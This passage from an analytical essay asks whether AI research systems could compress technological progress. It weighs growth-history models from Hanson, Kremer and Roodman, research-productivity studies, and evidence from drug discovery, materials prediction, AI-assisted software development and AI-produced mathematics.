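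A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks, given how much thought machines could devote to them. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the present waits permanent, but someone who doubts extreme compression only has to show that some of the waiting would remain. If three years of the 20-year technology's timeline are unavoidable, it can't be compressed sevenfold.

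### Faster building and adoption

Vinge thought even large investments in old technology would not delay the adoption of new technology. In his 1998 replies, he predicted an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technologies would be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt them. He added that the owners of the old infrastructure might see this as an enormous disaster.

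Whether he is right depends on costs. An owner who has already paid for a power station will keep it as long as running it costs less than building and running a replacement. If the old station produces electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour and a new design costs $50, including construction, the owner will keep the old station until it wears out, perhaps for decades. If the new design costs $25, the owner should scrap the old station immediately. So Vinge's prediction requires new technologies that cost less in total than the old ones cost just to run. Software often meets this condition because it can run on devices people already own, but new bridges and houses rarely do because existing ones cost little to keep using.

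Building the replacements also takes time. Factories that replaced 0.1% of the old equipment each year and never expanded would need a thousand years to replace it all. But automated factories could build more factories. If their output doubled every year, they would finish in about ten years, and if it doubled every three months, they would finish in about three years. This is probably the best reply to the claim that construction keeps its own pace, because the factories need not be very fast at first. They would need a steady supply of energy, materials and land, however, and any essential part that they couldn't make themselves would limit how fast they could expand.

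Adoption could speed up too if the users were machines. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies can use an improved system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. An automated business could also install a new design without retraining anyone. But much technology is for people. Chan and colleagues contrast a virus, which spreads by itself, with a vaccine, which people have to manufacture, distribute and give to each recipient. They accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

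### Laboratories far ahead of society

Invention could therefore speed up enormously while daily life changed much more slowly. In the 1998 posts collected by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney expected this gap because people are naturally conservative and there is so much existing technology. He thought it might produce "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together.

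The 20-year technology shows how large the gap could be. Suppose invention becomes 100 times faster and testing becomes eight times faster, because experiments are better and more of them run in parallel, but construction, approval and adoption take as long as before.

| End point | Years before | Years after | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A design that has passed its tests | 12 | 1.04 | 11.5 |
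| Wide use | 20 | 9.04 | 2.2 |

The timescale would have shrunk more than tenfold if measured to a tested design, but roughly halved if measured to wide use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly separate invention, application and diffusion because each has its own speed.

After the first few years, the pace of change depends on whether adoption is only slow or also limited in quantity. Suppose laboratories used to finish one technology a year and now finish ten, and each takes another eight years to reach wide use. If society can take up any number at once, 20 will be in wide use after ten years, and ten more will follow every year. The long wait would then only delay the acceleration, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argued. But if people can absorb only one new technology a year, as Hanson's reply to Finney implies, at least 90 of the 100 finished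 by then will not yet be in wide use. Picking the best ten would help, but it would still bring far less than a century's worth of change.

Hanson gave no evidence for a fixed limit, and the limit probably varies by field. A hospital can train only so many staff each year, while a company whose work is already automated could adopt many new programs at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a similar difference could arise between AI companies and their customers. AI systems might rapidly get better at the narrow skills that AI research needs without improving as much at the broader skills that the rest of the economy needs. AI companies, which both invent and use these systems, would then see their own research accelerate, while their customers would notice much less change.

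## What past acceleration shows

In 1998, Hanson used the history of technological change to argue against Vinge, whom he took to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, including brains. Hanson objected that if progress means something like growth in world output, it had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains kept running at the same speed. He added that over the last century computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

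In a post the same day, Hal Finney replied that many factors no doubt influence progress, so powerful computers could still add to it even if other things caused the earlier accelerations. He suggested that computers had made little difference so far because there was not yet enough computing power, but that if it kept growing, it would exceed all human brainpower within a few decades.

Hanson granted that computers would make some difference, but without a fairly direct link between processor speed and growth, he saw no reason to expect as large a difference as Vinge did. Even if total computing power set the pace, he thought the economy might double only every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. At the 15-year doubling time Hanson gave for the economy in 1998, a century of growth is about 6.7 doublings. At two years each, those would take about 13 years, which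 is nearly as fast as today's forecasters expect.

The history of brains shows that past accelerations did not need faster thinkers, but not whether faster thinking would cause another acceleration. To judge that, we need to know what caused the earlier accelerations and whether faster thinking would act in the same way.

### More people with the same brains

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause in a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*. One person's idea can help everybody, so a larger population produces more useful ideas each year. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because populations grew until food ran short. In the simplest version, every person has the same small chance of improving technology by a given percentage, and the population $P$ rises in step with technology. The population then grows at the rate

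$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = gP$$

where $g$ is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series of computer doublings, and the population becomes infinite in a finite time.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports Kremer's finding that each doubling of the population up to 1960 multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3, slightly more than the simple version predicts. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. Those that began with more people developed technology faster. However, there were only a handful of such regions, and they also differed in their climates, crops and animals.

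The relationship no longer holds. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, as Roodman notes, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, and population growth slowed to about 1% a year. Better technology no longer led to more people, partly because parents chose to have fewer children and educate them for longer.

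### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Without its random shocks and its allowance for depreciation, the model is

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

where $y$ is world output and $s$ is a constant. Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46%. The random shocks represent accidents of history, such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The fitted model makes it almost certain that output will eventually become infinite, with 2047 as the median year.

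Roodman doesn't believe output can be infinite. He suggests that the forecast may still be right that output will increase greatly, most likely because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than its recent record implies.

The 2047 date also requires faster growth than the world has had recently. In the simplified equation, an economy growing at rate $g$ reaches infinite output in $1/(Bg)$ years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6% a year, which would put the explosion around 2069. For an explosion by 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. Recent growth is therefore well below the curve that fits the longer record.

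Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explained the same history as a few jumps between periods of steady exponential growth. He found that three such periods, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit two million years of estimated output well. In each period, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, at a rate about a hundred times faster than in the period before. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new period within the next century, with output doubling in days. An earlier post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), had put the next doubling time between one month and four years.

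The range is wide because history contains only two jumps. According to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. The essay expects the factor to fall fourfold each time, which would make the next one 15. Applying each factor to an economy that doubles every 15 years gives very different results:

| Assumed jump | New doubling time | Time for a century's growth at the old rate |
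|---|---|---|
| 250-fold, as with farming | 22 days | 5 months |
| 60-fold, as with industry | 3 months | 20 months |
| 15-fold, if the factor keeps falling | 1 year | 6.7 years |

Two data points can't show which rule is right, or whether there will be another jump at all.

Roodman's smooth curve and Hanson's jumps both fit the data well, so the data are not enough to choose between them. The figures for early output rest mostly on guesses about population, and estimates for 10,000 BCE run from about 1 million to 10 million people. If there were 200 million people by the year 1, the population grew by an average of 0.05% a year from the lowest estimate or 0.03% from the highest. Neither average shows whether growth sped up gradually or in a few bursts.

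Roodman acknowledges that estimates of population and income quickly become less certain further back in time. His model may also fit the data too closely. Most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth would if its shocks were the right size. One possible reason is that historians' estimates for early dates are smoother than the actual history.

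If past growth followed a smooth curve, the forces behind it will produce more acceleration unless something interrupts them, as the shift to smaller families did. If growth instead came in jumps, the next acceleration requires a new way of producing things, and we can predict little about its size or date from earlier jumps. On either account, growth sped up many times over while the speed of the human brain stayed the same.

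### Kurzweil's milestones

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the broader claim that the rate of progress itself doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate grows continuously, the total is about 14,800 years. Counting each whole decade at its final rate gives a total close to Kurzweil's. With continuous growth, the first decade to contain a century of progress at the 2001 rate would begin around 2029.

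Part of his evidence was a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. Historians had tried this before. In a 1947 work that Roodman describes, François Meyer identified upswings in human development in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40% of the one before. Extending the pattern puts the next upswing around 2013 and infinitely many more between then and 2200.

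The main criticism of such charts is that people choose the milestones, and they remember recent events in more detail. Suppose important events have always occurred at a constant rate, but the chance that somebody lists one is inversely proportional to how long ago it happened. The expected number of listed events between $a$ and $b$ years ago is then

$$k \ln\frac{b}{a}$$

for some constant $k$. The list would contain as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 10,000 to 100,000 years ago. A perfectly steady history would look like an acceleration towards the present, and somebody who drew the chart in 1850 would have found one that led to 1850.

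In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil answered by combining 15 lists from different sources, which showed the same pattern. That makes it unlikely that he picked events to suit himself. But if every compiler knows more about recent centuries than about the Stone Age, adding more lists does not remove the bias toward recent events.

His figures for the falling cost of computation don't have this problem, because they are based on prices and counts of calculations per second. They show exponential improvement, but Hanson argued that this improvement in computers had not brought a similar acceleration elsewhere.

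### Whether more minds are evidence about faster ones

If more people sped up technological change, people who think faster might too. In the idea production function, making every researcher ten times faster raises the output of ideas at least as much as having ten times as many researchers. On this reasoning, Kremer's evidence supports Vinge, even though it concerns larger populations rather than faster thinking.

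But a larger population can run more experiments as well as do more thinking. Suppose a region of 1,000 farming villages grows to 2,000 of the same size. Twice as many people might think of crossing two kinds of wheat, but there are also twice as many fields in which to try it and twice as many households to eat the result. If the people in the original 1,000 villages instead thought twice as fast, they would still have the same fields and one harvest a year. The history of population is therefore evidence about what happens when thought and experiments increase together, and much weaker evidence about what happens when only thought increases.

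Better communication is a closer comparison with serial speed because it shortens the wait between one person's discovery and the next person's use of it. The Foresight essay argues that an advance in handling information came before each jump in growth, with writing and its forerunners before farming, and printing and science before industry. It adds that the number of scientific papers has doubled about every 15 years since the 1700s, the same doubling time the industrial economy later reached. Since computing roughly doubles every year, the essay predicts that the economy eventually will too, though it calls this "a shot in the dark".

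The farming half of the pattern is especially doubtful. True writing appeared thousands of years after farming, so the essay has to count cave pictures and tally marks as forerunners of writing. Later improvements in communication do not obviously fit either. In 1866, a lasting telegraph cable cut the time to send a message across the Atlantic from about ten days to minutes, and the telephone, radio and internet followed. Yet Roodman notes that American output per person has grown steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. Faster communication may have prevented a slowdown, but growth did not visibly accelerate.

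### Faster computers and more researchers

The arithmetic in Finney's reply about computers is sound. Suppose computers start with a millionth of humanity's capacity for problem-solving and double it every two years. After 30 years, they add only about 3% to the total. They match humanity after 40 years and have about 32 times its capacity after 50. An observer would see almost no change for three decades and then an enormous one, so Hanson could not have ruled out such an effect from the record available in 1998.

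But Finney's explanation is hard to test until computers reach that point. It also treats problem-solving as a single total that people and machines both add to. Computers passed all of humanity at arithmetic long ago, but the tasks left to people continued to limit overall progress.

Productivity figures do not show a jump when computers arrived. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that productivity usually rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. For example, if productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% when it reaches 200. Philippon also argues that the yearly amount has increased only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, all before electronic computers. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that professional forecasts also match the additive pattern better than constant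 percentage growth.

The number of researchers has increased greatly as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth rate of productivity into two parts:

$$\text{growth} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing American spending on research and other intellectual products, including software and films, by the earnings of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this estimate rose 23-fold, while growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity, which is growth divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 41.

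Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in narrower fields, where one might expect better measures of research and its results. In the clearest case, computer chips, Moore's law had held for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the number of researchers had to rise almost 24-fold to keep corn and soybean yields growing at the same pace.

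The chip figures are the closest thing to a test of Hanson's remark that engineers' design tasks got harder as the engineers got smarter. Over four decades of doublings, the number of components on a chip rose about a million-fold, and designers used the resulting computers to design the next chips, yet they still needed 18 times as many people. Nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand, so without faster computers they might have needed far more people or had to stop. The figures show that faster calculation did not make progress accelerate, but they can't be used to work out how much slower progress would have been without it.

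### Harder ideas and faster growth

Over the long run, growth accelerated even though each idea may have been harder to find than the last. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that this happened because people also got better at finding ideas and devoted more resources to it, and that over most of history these gains outpaced the growing difficulty.

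In Roodman's theoretical model, higher output pays for more research, people, equipment and education, all of which raise output further. Diminishing returns to research have to be extremely severe to stop this loop. Growth in his example is explosive whenever the exponent $\beta$ in the idea production function is below 10. Adapting Bloom and colleagues' method to his model, he estimates a $\beta$ of about 4 for the United States from 1930 to 2015, well within the explosive range.

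This result depends on population growing with output. If we repeat the calculation with a fixed population and change nothing else, $\beta$ has to be below about 2.6, so a value of 4 no longer meets the condition. This may be one reason growth accelerated when technology fed more people but stopped accelerating after families became smaller. The exact thresholds depend on exponents that Roodman chose for illustration.

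It also suggests a stronger reason than speed alone to expect machine researchers to accelerate technological change. An economy that could spend its output on building more workers would restore the link between output and the number of workers, which broke when families became smaller. But machines would have to replace people throughout the economy, because the people in this part of the model produce goods as well as ideas.

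### Patents that do not raise growth

Bloom and colleagues defined an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, rather than counting ideas directly. They remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If the economy made less use of new inventions, their method would show research productivity falling even if companies produced as many inventions per researcher as before.

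Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). They linked American patents to confidential Census Bureau records of private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. Because patents vary greatly in importance, they also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and citations by other companies. They then estimated how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

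In their data, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, much as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half overall. This ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which may explain why studies limited to those companies had found a decline.

Extra research spending also became more effective. The elasticity of patents with respect to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so a company that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more at the end. After allowing for research spending and other measures of research effort, Fort and colleagues found a clear general fall in patenting in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.

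The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, sales per worker tended to grow 1.2 percentage points faster at a company whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster over five years. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. In a separate analysis of total sales, patent growth accounted for about 27% of patenting companies' sales growth over the whole period. The growth that patents and employment could not explain had declined, and was slightly negative in the decade after 2007.

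These estimates are correlations, and patent counts leave out trade secrets and many other ideas. Rising patents per dollar could also mean that companies had become more eager to patent. Fort and colleagues reply that a large increase in worthless patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues relate *percentage* growth in a company's patents to percentage growth in its sales. A company with 100 patents needs 10 more to increase its stock by 10%, while one with 1,000 needs 100 more. So even if the relationship between the two growth rates is steady, the same percentage growth in sales can require more and more patents. They also point out that more research can increase the number of new patents each year without raising the rate at which the stock grows.

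They still identify different obstacles. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy is short of new ideas, and a huge number of machine researchers would address the shortage directly, although each further advance would require more of them. Fort and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes after invention. Companies may benefit less from one another's ideas than they used to, perhaps because dominant companies keep competitors from using them. In that case, machine researchers could produce far more patents without a similar increase in growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* uses Fort and colleagues' study to question whether adding researchers is enough to speed up growth. Goldschlag, who co-wrote the study, works at the group, so this is not an independent endorsement.

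Inventions may also go out of date sooner. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but concludes that the results of research must also have become obsolete faster as technological rivalry increased. If a rival's improvement wipes out a company's advantage after five years instead of ten, both companies may find research worthwhile even though much of each one's gain comes at the other's expense. Much faster invention could intensify this rivalry.

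### Adoption has accelerated too

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Fink and colleagues' figures are similar, with the mean lag falling by a factor of about 3.6, from 51 years for the telephone to 14 for the cellphone, which was invented 97 years later.

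Recent lags can look shorter than they really are. In 2026, the longest lag anyone can observe for a technology invented in 2000 is 26 years. Any country that takes 60 years to adopt it will be missing from the average until then. This affects the cellphone figure less because nearly every country now has cellphones.

New technologies can also spread quickly when they use what older ones put in place. A company adding 4G can put it on masts that already carry earlier networks, and many of its customers already own phones. AI-designed software could spread in the same way, but a new kind of power station lacks this advantage if it needs a different site, fuel supply and workforce. The record therefore suggests that adoption lags are not fixed, but they took about a century to shorten, and by well under a factor of ten.

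### A gradual rise and a sudden one

Research effort rose 23-fold in the twentieth century while growth held steady or slowed. This does not rule out a large acceleration from machine researchers, because the rise took about 70 years. In the model with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, effort that rises this gradually yields roughly 70 years of ordinary progress in 70 years. If effort instead jumped 23-fold at once and stayed there, the next decade would yield roughly 58 years of ordinary progress. Diminishing returns would then slow progress again, as they do after Hanson's one-time speed-up.

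The twentieth-century record therefore weakens the case for lasting acceleration more than the case for one compressed decade. No sudden 23-fold rise occurred across the whole economy during that century, so the record can't confirm the model's figure of 58 years.

Governments have suddenly increased research in single fields. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, after about three years of intense work by the Manhattan Project. Many of the world's best physicists took part, but they were a small fraction of the more than 100,000 people the project employed at its peak. About nine-tenths of the money went on building plants and producing the material for the bombs. The government paid for several methods of producing that material at once, before anyone knew which would work, and was ready to use the bombs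 once they were built. The increase in research was part of what made the project fast, but it came with more construction, parallel testing and a guaranteed customer.

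## What happened where options became cheap to produce

The Manhattan Project expanded research, testing and construction together. In four other fields, new methods made options much easier to produce, but the capacity to test and use them grew more slowly. This happened in drug chemistry in the 1980s and 1990s. It has happened in materials science, programming and mathematics in the past few years, mostly because of AI.

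### Drugs

A chemist who makes molecules one at a time might finish a few dozen a year. Combinatorial chemistry joins building blocks in every combination, so three sets of 100 blocks give a million molecules. Laboratories then use high-throughput screening to test each one against a protein involved in a disease. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that combinatorial chemistry raised the number of molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Screening a collection of molecules became about ten times cheaper between the mid-1990s and 2012.

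The number of new drugs per research dollar still halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, so a new drug in 2010 took nearly 100 times as much research spending, after inflation, as one in 1950. People in the industry call this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Most of the money went to drug candidates that failed, and candidates had become more likely to fail in clinical trials than in the 1970s.

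*Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs* (Newman and Cragg, 2012) surveyed the drugs approved from 1981 to 2010 and could trace only one to a molecule that combinatorial chemistry had produced from scratch. But chemists had successfully used the method to improve existing molecules.

Scannell and Bosley explain the contrast with a model of how developers choose candidates. Each candidate has an early score $Y$, such as how strongly it binds to a protein, and a final result $R$, such as how well it would do in patients. The correlation between them is the predictive validity, $\rho$, from the selection formula. A candidate is good if $R$ exceeds a threshold $r_t$, and the developer takes it forward if $Y$ exceeds a threshold $y_t$. The share of chosen candidates that turn out to be good is then

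$$P(R \ge r_t \mid Y \ge y_t)$$

Screening more molecules lets the developer raise $y_t$ and take forward only the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the effect when one molecule in a hundred is good and both measures follow normal distributions.

| Predictive validity, $\rho$ | Success rate when taking the top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
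| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

A developer who starts at $\rho = 0.4$ and takes the top 1 in 1,000 gains more from raising $\rho$ to 0.5 than from screening ten times as many molecules. If $\rho$ falls to 0.3, the developer must screen about 60 times as many to get back to 14%. Scannell and Bosley find that a change of 0.1 in $\rho$ outweighs a tenfold change in screening over much of the range they studied. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would regard a tenfold gain in screening as large and a change of 0.1 in a correlation as experimental noise.

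Several mediocre tests don't easily make up for the lack of a good one. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70. A second test can even lower the success rate if it mostly agrees with the first and predicts little about patients.

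Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity fell because good tests became less needed as they succeeded. Once a laboratory test predicts well which drugs will treat a disease, developers use it to find good drugs and then have less reason to look for more. Research moves to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests have been poor guides to what helps patients.

According to the model, a modest fall in predictive validity could have cancelled enormous gains in chemistry, but nobody measured the average validity of drug tests over those sixty years, so we can't tell whether it did. Regulators also became stricter, and new drugs had to improve on a growing number of good ones. The decline in research productivity stopped around 2010, and *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the recovery to better information about which proteins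 cause disease, much of it from human genetics. That is consistent with validity having been the problem, although companies had also moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

AI has since made good molecules quicker to find. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, says it needs 12 to 18 months to find a molecule ready for the last safety studies before human trials, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. Suppose a drug normally takes 12 years from first idea to approval, including 3.5 years for this step. Cutting the step to 1.25 years would reduce the total to 9.75 years, a compression factor of 1.23. Any further compression has to come from faster trials or fewer failures.

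Trial results for AI-discovered drugs are mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts the molecules that had finished each phase by the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dosage, 21 of 24 had succeeded, compared with a historical rate of roughly half. In phase 2, which tests for signs that the drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the usual rate. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the phase 1 advantage lasted and later phases succeeded at their usual rates, roughly twice as many molecules would make it through all the trials.

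Results from individual phase 2 trials have been mixed. The best-known success is Insilico's rentosertib, for a scarring disease of the lungs. Insilico used AI to propose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. In results from 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained about 98 ml of lung capacity on average over 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost about 20 ml. But the trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed in 2023, and Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last.

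The most advanced is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus and Schrödinger designed with physical simulation and machine learning. Takeda, which bought the drug, reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in phase 3 trials. Another company's approved drug already acted on the same protein, so developers had good reason to expect that blocking the protein would help. Computers helped find a better molecule for a known purpose, which is easier than finding out what causes a disease.

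### Materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. DeepMind called this "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", but knowing a structure is not the same as having a new material, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster new materials arrive.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a system that altered known crystals and generated new chemical formulas, then used neural networks to estimate which results would be stable. A slower physical calculation checked the promising ones, and the networks were then trained on the results. A crystal counted as a discovery if it had lower energy than any known combination of materials with the same ingredients, so that it should not break down into them. About 381,000 of the structures remained stable when they were also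 compared with one another. Adding these to the 48,000 stable crystals on record increased the total about ninefold.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that the calculations can identify crystals that exist, but not that GNoME sped up anybody's work, since those laboratories had made the crystals without its help.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many entries swapped one element for a similar one in a familiar crystal, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that hardly anybody could use. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", because they thought a material should have some demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by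 its claims.

GNoME's calculation is a fairly reliable test of stability, but an engineer needs to know much more. The calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't show how to make the compound or whether the compound would be useful.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make such compounds quickly but had trouble checking what it had made. It used GNoME's data to help choose its targets, and its team reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automatic analysis had often misread the X-ray measurements, and that about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms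 were less neatly arranged than predicted. The Berkeley group defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

At the A-Lab's pace of about 3.4 attempts a day, one such laboratory would need around 300 years to try all 381,000 structures. A rich company could afford a hundred of them, which could finish in three years. But if their analysis were unreliable, researchers would have to repeat much of the work and then measure whether each compound conducted, stored or absorbed anything useful.

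Other systems aim at useful properties from the start. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, generates crystals with properties the user specifies. As a test, its team had one of these crystals made, and it was somewhat easier to compress than they had specified. A critic then pointed out that chemists had known the compound since the 1970s.

By the end of 2025, no widely reported product used a GNoME structure. That is weak evidence against GNoME, because two years is very little time to turn a new material into a product. John Goodenough's group identified lithium cobalt oxide as a battery material in 1980, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries with it in 1991. DeepMind seems to regard testing as the next obstacle. In December 2025 it announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain that would make and measure hundreds of compounds a day.

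### Software

Programs are much easier to test than drugs or crystals. A programmer can run thousands of automated tests in minutes, release a change the same day and undo it if it causes trouble. If testing were the only obstacle, a large increase in AI-written code should greatly increase the amount of useful software.

One company came fairly close to this in its own software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the company's attempt to double its developers' output with AI. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the main program. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers made about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, and merging kept pace.

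The company kept pace by changing how it checked the work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month. If the total number of requests rose 1.8-fold, the number that no person reviewed must have risen about fivefold.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, which suggests that human review had been catching few serious faults or that AI review caught most of the same ones. But developers only undo a change if somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. People also still slowed the process where they were involved. AI-written requests received 9% more human comments and took 22% longer from start to finish than other requests of similar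 size by the same author in the same month, though they may have been harder changes.

More steps remain between merging a change and releasing software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who did not, and compared their later output. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

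The gain shrank at every later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. New apps became somewhat more common in the four app marketplaces the study covered, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) gives different figures for the same study, 741% more code and 20% more releases, which would mean the gain shrank even more.

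Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, and estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI and human effort. With AI coding in place of thought and human work in place of experiments, the equal-weight formula gives a 24% rise in output for 2.8 times as much coding, and only 26% for unlimited coding. Their estimate may not weight the two equally, but the example shows why much better coding tools might add few releases unless they also took over the surrounding work.

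The flat downloads probably have a different cause. People have limited time and many already have an app for most purposes, so a new app often has to replace an old one. Total downloads could stay level even if the new apps were better. Software that a company writes for its own use never appears in an app marketplace. Agents that work on their own are also so recent that many projects they helped start may not have gained users yet.

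### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The manuscripts address 90 of the top 500 open math problems in one AI-made ranking.

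Mathematicians publish well over 100,000 papers a year, so the release added less than 1% to the volume. The change was that hard problems became cheaper to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about eleven times as much, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a month or two.

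Mathematics also has the most exact test of the four fields, because a computer can check any proof written in Lean. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with such proofs, or about 34%. An OpenAI representative said about half the results lacked full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. So between a third and a half had machine-checked proofs, and experts have to read the rest.

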